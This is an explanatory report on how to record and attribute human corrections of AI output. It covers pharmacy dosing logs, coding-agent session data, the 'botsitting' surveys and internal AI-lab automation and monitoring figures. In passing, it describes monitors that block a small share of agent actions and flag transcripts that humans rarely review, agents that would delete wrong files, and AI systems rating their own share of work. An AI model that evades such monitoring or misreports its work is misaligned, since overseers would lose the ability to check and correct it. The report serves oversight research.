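# Recording and attributing the effects of human correction and mentorship in AI-supported systems

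## What counts as a human correction, and why does its effect go unseen?

People who work with AI systems routinely change what those systems produce. A pharmacist alters a dose suggested by a prescribing program, a planner raises a computed sales forecast, or an engineer stops a software agent (an AI program that carries out a task over many steps) before it deletes the wrong files. People also teach the systems and one another, so that later work needs less fixing. Finding out what this effort achieves requires attribution, which means stating how much of an outcome was due to a particular contribution. Attribution is hard here because a successful correction usually leads to an ordinary good outcome, which looks the same as one that needed no correction.

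### Four kinds of human act

An intervention is any human act that changes what an AI-supported system would otherwise have done. An office manager who pastes this year's price list into an assistant before asking it for quotations has intervened, even though she hasn't edited any output. A correction is an intervention that edits, replaces, rejects or stops a particular output or action, as when a translator fixes a wrong delivery date in a machine-translated contract. An override is a correction in which a person decides against the system's recommendation. For example, a bakery's ordering program recommends 400 loaves for Saturday, but the shop manager orders 600 because he knows a street festival will pass the shop.

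Mentorship is teaching that affects the later work of another person or an AI system. For example, a senior nurse shows a new colleague that an AI charting assistant tends to mix up patients with the same surname. Months later, on a different ward, the colleague catches such a mix-up.

Every override is therefore a correction, and every correction is an intervention. Mentorship overlaps with all of these, since a lesson often starts from a correction. Under these definitions, someone who reads an output carefully, finds nothing wrong and passes it on has not intervened, however long the reading took, because they changed nothing. This kind of reading is very common, and figures on working time tend to mix it with fixing.

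Human correction takes place within socio-technical systems, whose results depend on people, tools and working arrangements together. Crick (2026), in *Botsitting*, gives the example of a briefing paper for a policy decision. AI can quickly produce a believable first draft, but someone with the right expertise still has to check the sources and reasoning and make sure that the advice fits the decision. If the finished briefing is sound, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the draft was sound from the start or an adviser removed a bad source.

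### The counterfactual

The effect of a correction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the same case without it (the counterfactual).

Take an invented example. A hospital's program suggests drug doses, and over a year a pharmacist corrects 100 of them. Suppose that someone could see both courses of events for every dose:

| Corrected doses | Outcome with the correction | Outcome had the dose gone out unchanged | Effect of the correction |
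|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | no harm | harm | prevented a harm |
| 80 | no harm | no harm | none |
| 5 | harm | no harm | caused a harm |

The program's uncorrected suggestions would have harmed 15 patients. With the pharmacist's corrections, 5 were harmed, a net reduction of 10. In 80 of 100 cases, her work made no difference to the patient's health.

The hospital's log holds 95 entries of the form "dose corrected, no harm" and 5 of the form "dose corrected, harm". It has no column for what would have happened without the correction, so the entries for the 15 patients whom the pharmacist saved are identical to those for the 80 who were never in danger.

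For each dose, let Y₁ be 1 if the patient comes to harm with the correction and 0 if not, and let Y₀ be the same for the dose left unchanged. The net number of harms prevented is the sum of Y₀ − Y₁ over all 100 doses. The log shows that the sum of Y₁ is 5. The sum of Y₀ is 15 in the example, but the log has no data on it, so from the log alone it could be anything from 0 to 100. The net effect could therefore be anywhere from 5 extra harms, if the pharmacist changed only safe doses, to 95 harms prevented, if every original dose would have caused harm.

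More diligent record-keeping helps only in part. If the log also holds the original dose, an expert can judge how dangerous it looked, but that yields an estimate of the missing column and not an observation of it. Nor can the hospital simply compare the corrected doses with those the pharmacist let through, because she picked out the ones that looked wrong. (Estimating prevented harm is a subject in its own right.)

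People are also likely to draw one-sided conclusions from such a log. It lists the five harms with names and dates, each beside a correction, but it has no entries for the 15 avoided harms because they never happened. A supervisor who relies only on the entries sees five apparent failures and no demonstrable successes.

### Why prevention earns less credit than rescue

Manufacturers had this problem long before AI. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why proven methods of improving production so often fail in the companies that adopt them. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, semiconductors, telecommunications and cars. The title is a remark by an engineer at a car company. They attribute the failures to the interaction of "tools, equipment, workers, and managers", which makes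 the problem socio-technical in the sense above.

In their model, output is the time people spend working multiplied by the capability of the process. Working 20% longer might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. Improving capability, such as through better maintenance, better training or removing the cause of a defect, raises the output of every later hour. These gains take a few months to appear for a simple machine and perhaps several years for something like product development, and capability decays if nobody maintains it.

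The loop that starves prevention of time then runs as follows:

1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press people to produce more.
2. People give up breaks and work overtime. Once they have no more hours to give, they cut the time they spend on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects.
3. Output rises at once, because capability does not fall on the day the maintenance stops.
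4. Capability erodes, breakdowns and defects increase, and the shortfall comes back larger than before.
5. Managers press harder, and even less time remains for prevention.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Neglecting prevention improves results at first and worsens them later. The loop can also run the other way, with fewer breakdowns freeing time for still more prevention, but an organisation that invests in prevention sees its results get worse before they improve.

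The paper gives a worked example of why managers misjudge the effect of their own pressure. Managers believe that their staff are slacking and apply pressure, and output rises by the equivalent of six extra working hours per person per week. Two of those hours come from extra effort, and the other four come from training and improvement work that people have quietly dropped. The managers cannot see the dropped work, so they credit all six hours to their pressure and overestimate its effect by a factor of three. Workers add to the error by hiding the shortcuts they took.

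Over the years, the mistake affects who gets promoted. Companies in the trap depend on people who save troubled projects at the last minute, so they promote them, and those people go on to favor others like themselves. Someone who prevented the crisis has no rescue to point to. The pharmacist is in the same position if she persuades the software's maker to repair the faulty dosing rule, because she will make fewer corrections the next year, and those corrections are the only visible trace of her work.

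Most of the evidence comes from interviews, case histories and simulations, which make the mechanism believable but don't measure how common it is. Stronger evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. A team there turned a model of the maintenance problem into a role-playing game, which let staff experience the difficult period in a few hours, and used it to start preventive maintenance at the company's plants. In plants that took up the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while in 23 comparable plants that did not, costs rose by 7%. The comparison plants give an estimate of what would have happened without the programme, which is the kind of information missing from the pharmacy table. The estimate is imperfect because the plants that joined may have differed from the rest to begin with.

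An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, and anyone judging the programme then would have seen only the expense. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

### Botsitting

Checking and correcting AI output is much the same sort of preventive work, and in 2026 it was given the name "botsitting". Crick, a co-author, describes a paper on botsitting in the *Journal of Computer Information Systems*, led by Yogesh Dwivedi. The paper distinguishes botsitting from designed oversight, in which an organisation has decided in advance who reviews what and when, and has set aside the time. Botsitting is the initially unplanned and often hidden work of verifying, interpreting, correcting or managing outputs when those arrangements turn out to be incomplete. Crick stresses that it need not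 be wasted effort, since a specialist who spots a missing assumption may be adding a good deal of value.

The paper is conceptual and has no measurements, but its distinction between designed review and botsitting is useful to anyone who wants to record corrections. A designed review point is a natural place to note what a person changed and why. Botsitting has no such point, so its corrections tend to become part of the finished document without any record of them.

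For the amount of time involved, the usual source is a survey. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, estimated that workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week botsitting. They surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on computers (3,000 in the United States and 1,500 each in the United Kingdom and Australia) between December 2025 and January 2026. The hours break down like this:

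| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI system context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its outputs | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

The respondents estimated their own time, so the figure depends on memory and on what each person counted as checking. The survey's publisher, Glean, sells AI software to companies, so it has an interest in how they explain their problems with AI. The sample also leans towards senior people, heavy adopters and the technology sector. I take the 6.4 hours as a sign that the work is substantial, but not as a measurement.

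It also includes time not spent on corrections. Supplying context is an intervention but corrects nothing, and much supervision presumably ends with the person leaving the output unchanged. On these figures, corrections take at most about four hours, and probably much less. The survey's definition of botsitting is broader than the paper's because it includes deliberate verification of high-stakes outputs, which some employers will have planned for.

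One comparison in the survey supports Crick's point about value. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality from AI spent 40% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least success. The workers estimated both the gains and the hours themselves.

Hinds and colleagues also describe something close to the shortcuts in Repenning and Sterman's factories. They argue that people stop checking when the work of checking is untracked and unrewarded. In their survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked. Of heavy AI users, 82% admitted to at least one such lapse, against 50% of light users. This difference would fit a trap in which overload drives out checking, but it would fit equally well with heavy users having more occasions to slip. A single survey cannot show which came first.

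### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusual company, but its records give a closer look. Its study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), found that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the ratio compares the running time of sessions that employees direct, excluding any wait of more than 30 minutes, with headcount at an assumed 40 hours a week. The ratio needs careful reading because shorter waits apparently count as agent hours, and *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person's input.

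Employees have responded by managing agents more and doing less of the underlying work themselves. This "meta-work", as the study calls it, includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards and setting agents to review one another. It rose from about 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to a Chinese summary of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Most meta-work is intervention but not correction. An engineer who sets one agent to check another helps catch errors she may never see.

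The study also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the results by department. Reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers cannot be reading all of it. If a log contains no correction to a piece of agent output, a person may have approved the output, or no one may have looked at it.

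Some of the study's results have the same problem as the pharmacy log. The researchers compared code that agents had generated with code that the same employee had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They measured how much of each the company deleted or reversed within 90 days and found no statistically significant difference. Agents may write code that lasts as well as the engineers' own, but the rates could also be this close because engineers repaired weaker agent code before accepting it. The count would miss those repairs because it starts only once the code is in the codebase.

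## What should be recorded when a person corrects an AI system?

A record of a correction has to start with the system's original proposal, before anyone changed it, to capture the early repairs that Anthropic's code comparison missed. It also needs to include enough about the person's decision for someone else to judge it months later, when the people involved have forgotten the case.

### The minimum record

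Seven fields cover most of what anyone will later want to ask:

| Field | What goes in it | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| System's proposal | The exact output, the version of the system and the data it used | What would have gone out if nobody had stepped in? |
| What the person knew | The information in front of the person, especially anything the system lacked | Did the person have extra facts, or did they judge the same facts differently? |
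| Action | Approved, edited, replaced, rejected or stopped | Did the person intervene, and how? |
| Reason | A line or two in the person's own words | What error was the person trying to prevent? |
| Time | When the proposal appeared, when the person opened it and when they acted | Did the person have time to read it, and what had they seen by then? |
| Final output | What actually took effect | How much of the proposal survived? |
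| Link to outcome | Where, when and for what someone will check | What happened afterwards? |

An entry also needs a case number and the name or role of whoever acted. Recording names makes it possible to divide credit later, but it also tempts managers to judge staff by the log.

The system's original proposal is the easiest field to lose, because many programs overwrite a draft as soon as someone edits it. Even an exact copy shows only what the system would have sent out without the correction, not what would have happened as a result. For example, a nurse at the bedside might have caught a wrong dose.

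The record should separate what the person knew from their reason, because the same reason can fit different kinds of correction. The bakery manager who raised the bread order because of a street festival knew a fact that his ordering program lacked, and the shop can supply it next time. If he had raised the order with no more information than the program had, he would have been disagreeing with its forecast, and the shop would need sales figures from many such days to find out whose judgement was better. The reason "expect higher demand" would fit both cases.

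People who correct an AI system should write down their reason before they learn the outcome. Once they know that a patient bled, for example, they will struggle to remember how uncertain the case looked beforehand.

### A complete record for one dose

In this invented case, a man weighing 80 kg has a blood clot in his leg, and a hospital's dosing program proposes enoxaparin, an injected drug that prevents clotting. The kidneys remove enoxaparin, so it builds up in patients with poor kidney function and can cause bleeding. Doctors estimate kidney function by creatinine clearance, and when it is below 30 ml per minute, they usually give the same dose once a day instead of twice.

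| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and person | Admission 20417, order 3; ward pharmacist |
| System's proposal | Enoxaparin 80 mg every 12 hours. Program version 4.2, using a weight of 80 kg and a creatinine clearance of 65 ml/min from a test three months ago |
| What the person knew | The same chart, plus a blood test that the laboratory reported at 09:20, giving a creatinine clearance of 24 ml/min |
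| Action | Edited: interval changed from 12 hours to 24, size of injection unchanged |
| Reason | "Kidney function too low for twice-daily dosing, risk of bleeding. Program used an old result." |
| Time | Proposed 09:12, opened 09:31, edited 09:34 |
| Final output | Enoxaparin 80 mg every 24 hours; doctor signed at 09:40, nurse gave first dose at 10:05 |
| Link to outcome | Check chart on day 7 for bleeding and for new clots. Day 7: neither |

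The correction halved the daily dose, from 160 mg to 80 mg. The recorded times show that the laboratory's result arrived eight minutes after the program made its proposal, so the program could not have used it. To fix this, the hospital could have the program recalculate whenever a new result comes in. If the log entry had been only "dose corrected", someone might have concluded that the program's dosing rule was wrong and spent weeks looking for the fault.

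The outcome field covers clots as well as bleeding because too little enoxaparin can also cause harm. Recording only bleeding would miss the harm caused when a pharmacist cuts doses too far.

An expert can use the record to judge how serious the danger was, as hospitals have long done with pharmacists' intervention records. The record doesn't prove that the pharmacist prevented a bleed.

Software can automatically fill in the proposal, the action, the times and the final output, and it can pull the outcome from the patient's chart. The pharmacist has to type about two lines. Pharmacists on a busy ward probably wouldn't complete a much longer form.

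### Approvals

The log should include approvals, even though approving a proposal is not an intervention. Suppose the pharmacist corrects 100 of 2,000 proposed doses in one year and 150 of 4,000 the next. A log of corrections alone would show a 50% increase, and a reader might think that the program had got worse or the pharmacist had become more careful. A log that includes approvals would show that the correction rate fell from 5% to 3.75%.

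Approvals also include the errors that the reviewer missed. If a dose that the pharmacist approved harms a patient, a log that records only corrections has no entry for it, so the log can't be used to test her judgement about when to step in. Approved doses also give some evidence of what happens without a correction, because those patients received exactly what the program proposed, though the pharmacist did not choose which doses to approve at random.

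The log also has to separate "opened and approved" from "never opened". The time field helps, because someone who approves a forty-page contract six seconds after opening it has not read it.

Medical researchers have published very little of this. For *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to June 2025 and found 11 studies that compared AI advice for family doctors and other first-contact clinicians with usual care or older, non-AI tools. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the system, overrode it or relied on it. The reviewers had looked for these figures, since they sorted the safety information using DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical tests of AI that covers clinicians' agreement and overrides.

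The gap makes the other results hard to interpret. Naye and colleagues found fairly consistent improvements in workflow for structured tasks such as screening and referral, but limited and inconsistent effects on patients. When a system doesn't benefit patients, its advice may have been poor, clinicians may have ignored good advice, or they may have kept patients as safe as before only by constantly overriding bad advice. The first step in distinguishing these cases is to count approvals and overrides and track the outcome of each.

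The reviewers also rated the risk of bias as high in all four experiments and as serious or critical in the seven other studies. Researchers had chosen the safety outcomes in advance for only two of the 11 studies. Some of the clinics may have had override data in their logs that nobody analysed.

### Labels on lines of code

Programmers have better raw material than most people, because the version control systems they use already store every saved change with its author and date. These systems were not built to separate a person's typing from an agent's, however. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard published in January by the maker of an AI code editor, adds that information. Each trace record lists ranges of lines in a file and can give each range one of four labels:

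- human, for code that a developer wrote directly
- ai, for code that an AI system generated
- mixed, for AI output that a person edited or human code that an AI system edited
- unknown, for code whose origin nobody can determine

A developer can find out who wrote a line by looking up the revision that last changed it, opening the trace for that revision and finding the range that contains the line. In Cursor's sample record, lines 42 to 67 of one file carry the label "ai", the name of the Claude model that wrote them and an optional link to the conversation they came from. Cursor also supplies example software that captures a trace automatically when a file changes.

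This provenance is useful but a poor guide to corrections. The "mixed" label does not show whether a person repaired the agent's code or the agent repaired the person's. Ranges refer to lines that exist in the saved revision, so if an engineer deletes thirty faulty lines, there is nothing to label. Cursor also explicitly excludes assessments of whether a contribution is good or bad. That is reasonable for a format meant for exchanging records between tools, but someone who wants to know whether a change helped must join the trace to test results or fault reports.

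Another problem is that people often correct agents by talking to them. If an engineer notices that a program mishandles leap years and tells the agent to fix it, the agent rewrites the code and every line is labelled "ai". The engineer's contribution, noticing the error, appears only in the conversation.

### Records of whole coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset from Stanford University, contains conversations of this kind. The coding sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command. The logs link each session to the code that the developer finally saved and show which lines came from the person and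 which from the agent.

The researchers sorted users' prompts into corrections, rejections, failure reports and prompts with no pushback. They separately counted interruptions, where the user stops the agent mid-task. This report counts rejections as corrections too, and counts a failure report, such as a message that the program still crashes, as an intervention if it leads the agent to try again.

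In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3%.

Language models did the labelling because there were 229,000 prompts, too many for people to read. The researchers wrote instructions for each labelling task and had people label a sample, with moderate to high agreement between them. They then tried several models and wordings of the request, and used the combination that best matched the human experts' labels. For pushback, they gave the model the whole conversation up to the prompt it was labelling. Baumann and colleagues warn that such models make mistakes, so these rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The rates also come from early adopters who were willing to have their sessions published.

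Even so, the results show that line labels can omit much of what developers and agents contribute. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved, so the labels alone would show almost no human contribution. Yet developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in the others. The labels can also omit the agent's help. In 25% of sessions the developer wrote all the saved code, but the agent may have explained the existing program or found the bug.

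The two records compare with the minimum record as follows:

| Field | Agent Trace | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| System's proposal | Only through the optional link | Full transcript and code changes |
| What the person knew | No | Only what they typed |
| Action | A label on the lines that remain | Prompts, interruptions, edits and deletions |
| Reason | No | If the person typed one |
| Time | Time of the trace | Timing of each turn |
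| Final output | Line ranges | The saved code |
| Outcome | No | A security scan of the saved code |

SWE-chat also shows why records should include outcomes as well as what survived. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced made it into the saved version, and people chose not to keep most of the rest. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65% survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less careful users. Their automatic security scan gives some support to the second explanation but does not settle the question. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves.

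Some corrections may never reach the dataset, because a developer who gives up on an agent and closes the session may leave no trace. The researchers' ratings of how well sessions went averaged 73.2 out of 100. They calculated that the average would be 51.2 if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned, were missing from the dataset, and deserved a zero.

### Interaction cards in mathematics

Mathematicians have a different reason for keeping records. Few people can judge a specialised result, so exaggerated stories about what AI has proved spread easily. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes "human-AI interaction cards" to document the human and AI contributions behind a result. The team, at Google DeepMind, built a mathematics agent called Aletheia and published the full prompts and outputs behind its own results, so readers can compare what the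 agent first produced with the finished paper.

The team also placed each of its results on a grid by mathematical importance, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough, and by division of labour, as primarily human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous. The team classed one paper, which calculates constants called eigenweights, as essentially autonomous because Aletheia produced all its mathematical content. People still wrote the final text, because the team holds that an author must answer for everything in a paper and that only humans can do so.

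A transcript can leave out the knowledge behind a request, as the history of that paper shows. The mathematicians first tested AI models on a special case of the problem whose answer they already knew. When a model produced a proof they preferred to their own, they decided to try Aletheia on the general problem. That decision depended on knowing which question was open and worth asking. It would look like any other request in a list of prompts, so the record would need a sentence or two explaining it under "what the person knew".

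### Measures of the human share

Two of the largest AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research their AI systems carry out. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out several such figures to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. One is an R&D Automation Index, which rates R&D work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, no AI is involved. At AL3, the AI system collaborates with people. At AL4, it leads, doing most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, check and make the final decisions. At AL5, it works with no human involvement.

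*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. In Anthropic's example of AL4, an engineer gives Claude a report of an overnight data pipeline failure and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did.

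IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Claude models therefore rated how much of the work Claude leads. Anthropic concedes that the line between AL3 and AL4 is subjective and plans to bring in outside evaluators.

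The index rates kinds of work rather than single decisions, so better raters would not make it a record of corrections. Suppose two engineers each ask Claude to run an experiment. One glances at the result and accepts it. The other notices that the test data had leaked into the training data, which would have made the result worthless, and sends it back. Both experiments could count as AL4, because the AI system did most of the work and a person checked it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move from collaborating to leading as AI making more of the consequential decisions. An index of this kind can track that shift across a company, but it can't show that the second engineer caught the leak.

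Anthropic also counts how often its monitoring software intervenes. Of more than a billion agent decisions in August, the software blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000 according to IT之家. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and human reviewers see only about 50 of them. These counts don't measure the effects of intervening, since a blocked command might have destroyed a database or done nothing.

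OpenAI's figure comes from its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The success rate depends so much on the type of task that the overall figure could rise simply because researchers gave the agents more easy tasks.

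The rate shows roughly where people are still needed, but not what they did there. At the overall rate, the agents did not complete 54 of every 100 tasks unaided. In some of those, a researcher may have supplied one missing fact, and in others she may have redone the whole job or given up on it. Someone trying to improve the agents or credit the researcher would want to know which of these happened.

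Good mentorship could even make people's contribution look smaller on this measure. If an engineer spends a week writing clear instructions for the agents, the agents may finish more tasks alone the following month. The unaided rate would go up because the extra tasks would count as done without human help.

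## How can one tell that a correction prevented harm that never happened?

The claim that the pharmacist in the enoxaparin case prevented a bleed is an estimate. There are two established ways to make such an estimate for a single case. Experts can read the record and judge how likely harm would have been without the correction, as hospital pharmacists have long done. Engineers can also rerun the case in a simulation that leaves the correction out. Waymo, a self-driving car company, published a detailed example of this in 2020.

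### Scoring a single correction

Pharmacists mostly correct prescriptions that doctors wrote without AI, but the method also works for AI proposals because a rater needs only the original order, the facts of the case and the change. Twice-daily enoxaparin is equally dangerous for a man with failing kidneys whether a doctor or a program proposed it. However, a program with a faulty rule repeats its error for every patient who fits the rule, so a hundred corrections may have a single cause. Experts' sense of how often a mistake leads to harm also comes from human errors, so it is less useful when a program makes a mistake no doctor would make.

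The pharmacy studies use "intervention" for a pharmacist's recommendation, even one that the doctor turns down. One common way to score these is CLEO, a scale developed in France and named after its clinical, economic and organisational parts. Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Pharmacist Interventions in a Portuguese Hospital*, describe the three scores:

- The clinical score runs from −1, for an intervention that harms the patient, to 4, for one that prevents a death.
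- The economic score is −1 if direct treatment costs rise, 0 if they stay the same and 1 if they fall. It leaves out the cost of avoided harm, which the clinical score partly covers.
- The organisational score is −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the change makes the staff's work harder or easier.

*Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* (Berger, van der Linde and colleagues, 2026) gives some scored examples. An 84-year-old man took methotrexate for his arthritis once a week at home. The hospital mistakenly prescribed the same dose every day, and he had taken it for five days when the pharmacist noticed. Daily methotrexate can kill, so the correction scores 4 for clinical effect. It scores −1 for cost, because the man now needs extra treatment and monitoring, and 1 for organisation. Moving a woman's antidepressant from evening to morning because she was sleeping badly scores 1 for clinical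 effect and 0 for both cost and organisation.

Endalifer, Ayta and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-therapy-related problems and pharmacist interventions in the medical ward in northeast Ethiopia*, applied CLEO to 143 interventions on one hospital ward over four months. The clinical scores were:

| Clinical score | Meaning | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Avoided a death | 2 |
| 3 | Major benefit | 12 |
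| 2 | Moderate benefit | 30 |
| 1 | Minor benefit | 52 |
| 0 | No effect | 5 |
| −1 | Harmful | 7 |
| – | Undetermined | 35 |

About two-thirds of the interventions received a positive score, mostly for minor benefits. The seven harmful interventions matter as much as the two avoided deaths, because a hospital that counted only successes would miss them. The raters could not settle a quarter of the cases, even with the patients' charts.

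These scores are predictions. In the Portuguese study, doctors left the prescription unchanged after 43 of 144 interventions, yet about 80% of all 144 received a positive clinical score. So at least a dozen interventions received a positive score even though the prescription stayed the same. Someone using such scores to measure what corrections achieved should first remove the recommendations that nobody carried out.

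### Putting a price on avoided harm

Hospital managers who decide whether to employ another pharmacist usually want a sum of money. The Nesbit method, named after the lead author of an earlier pharmacy study, produces one by multiplying two numbers:

avoided cost = probability of harm without the intervention × cost of that harm

Raters choose the probability from a short list, usually 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. The analyst then adds up the avoided costs of all the interventions.

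In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital*, Ronan, Shannon and colleagues (2020) used the median of five raters' estimates and a cost of €1,084 for each adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. Suppose five raters put the chance of harm from the original enoxaparin dose at 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The median is 0.4, so the avoided cost is 0.4 × €1,084, or about €434. If one rater changes a 0.4 to 0.1, the median falls to 0.1 and the avoided cost to about €108. The rating scale has no value between 0.1 and 0.4, so one rater's choice between them can change the result by a factor of four.

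Ronan and colleagues valued 113 interventions in this way at €42,330. The pharmacist's 46 hours of work cost €2,559 at a senior salary, so the return was more than 16 to 1. At €1,084 per adverse drug event, the raters' judgments imply that the interventions prevented about 39 events, or about one for every three interventions.

A panel of four pharmacists and two doctors at Leipzig's university hospital was more cautious. For *The economic impact of clinical pharmacists in a tertiary care centre*, Borella, Ranft and colleagues (2026) gave the panel a random sample of the year's 3,562 accepted interventions that had led to some action. At a cost of €1,211 per event, the estimated savings for the whole year were €444,386, against €366,951 in wages, which left a net benefit of €13,467 per full-time pharmacist.

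These figures imply an average probability of harm of about 10%. The service needed 8.5% to cover its wages, so the conclusion that it paid for itself would not hold if the experts' average estimate were two percentage points lower. When Borella and colleagues set all the uncertain inputs to their least and most favourable values, the result ranged from a loss of €64,190 to a gain of €706,317. They acknowledge that such estimates rest on hypothetical scenarios.

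The formula also can't record harm done by a correction. Because a probability can't be negative, even a pharmacist's most harmful correction gets an avoided cost of zero. CLEO does have a score for harmful corrections.

In *Evaluating the economic impact of clinical pharmacist interventions*, Al-Badriyeh, Aboelbaha and colleagues (2025) estimated that 331 interventions at a women's hospital in Qatar avoided 170,995 riyals in costs from harm that might otherwise have occurred, while direct spending on treatment rose by 1,675 riyals. They reported a 100% probability that the total benefit was positive. However, their simulation varied the cost of harm by at most 20% and the probabilities by at most 15%. Even with both at their lowest, the avoided cost would be about 116,000 riyals, so the simulation could not have produced a loss.

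### Six years in Egypt

The largest of these studies comes from four private hospitals in Egypt. Alsetohy, El-fass and colleagues (2025), in *Economic impact and clinical benefits of clinical pharmacy interventions*, valued 19,240 interventions made between 2018 and 2023. They extended the basic formula to

avoided cost = T × (P × C + D) × I × S − W

P is the probability of harm, and C is the cost of that harm, calculated as extra days in hospital times the price of a day. D is any direct saving, such as the price of a drug the patient no longer needs. I is 1 if the doctor carried out the recommendation, 0 if not, and a value in between if nobody knows. S is scored the same way for whether the problem went away. W is the cost of the pharmacist's time.

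The paper defines T as the chance that someone else, such as a nurse or another doctor, would have fixed the problem. But it sets T to 1 when only a specialist pharmacist's review would have found the problem, so in practice T works as the chance that nobody else would have fixed it.

Alsetohy and colleagues took the probabilities from published research where they could and otherwise from an expert panel. They then calculated the savings twice, changing only the number of extra hospital days that each harm would have caused. The first calculation used a fixed two days, as many earlier studies had done. For the second, a panel of consultants set the number according to the severity of the harm and the patient's condition. A major harm, for example, meant 3.5 extra days for a critically ill patient and 1.5 for anyone else.

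| Patients | Fixed two days | Panel's estimates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | EGP 166.6 million | EGP 251.4 million | +51% |
| Others | EGP 29.4 million | EGP 14.0 million | −53% |
| All | EGP 196.0 million | EGP 265.3 million | +35% |

The interventions were the same in both columns, so the extra 69 million Egyptian pounds came entirely from the panel's opinion about lengths of stay. The panel's figures may well be more realistic, since harm probably keeps a critically ill patient in hospital longer. But the study had no comparison group of patients without clinical pharmacists, which Alsetohy and colleagues say was not feasible for practical and ethical reasons. A large number of cases does not make up for that, because if the panel overestimates the danger in the same way each time, the error grows with the number of interventions.

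### How far raters agree

If two experts read the same record and give it different scores, the score depends partly on the expert. Berger and colleagues tested this with 79 pharmacists from 56 German hospitals. Each pharmacist scored 20 cases from a pool of 50, and 61 of the pharmacists scored the same cases again two weeks later.

The pharmacists agreed well with their own earlier scores but poorly with one another. Agreement on the clinical score was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and anything below 0.67 is poor. Among pharmacists with at least ten years' experience, it was slightly lower, at 0.42. After a training video, 27 of the participants reached 0.54 on the clinical score, but agreement on the other two scores fell. Berger and colleagues suspect that some raters scored the seriousness of the original error instead of the value of the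 correction.

Earlier tests of CLEO in France, Switzerland and Vietnam found better agreement on the clinical score, between 0.63 and 0.71, but they used only seven to ten raters each and a more lenient statistic. Small groups from a few hospitals probably also share more habits. The Irish raters who supplied probabilities for the Nesbit method did no better than the Germans, with agreement ranging from 0.003, which is practically chance, to 0.623.

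Each rater is fairly consistent, so a hospital can use the same panel to compare two wards or two years. Comparing totals from different hospitals' panels is much riskier. The gap between one prevented event for every three interventions in Ireland and one for every ten in Leipzig could reflect different patients, different raters or the different lists of probabilities the raters chose from.

Who sits on the panel also matters. The members are usually pharmacists judging other pharmacists, sometimes their own colleagues, and the results often support employing more pharmacists. *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital*, an Irish study, counted 3,417 of 4,257 interventions as having prevented possible harm. The main author alone judged that the rest had no discernible effect. Adding doctors to the panel, as the Leipzig hospital did,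 partly remedies this problem.

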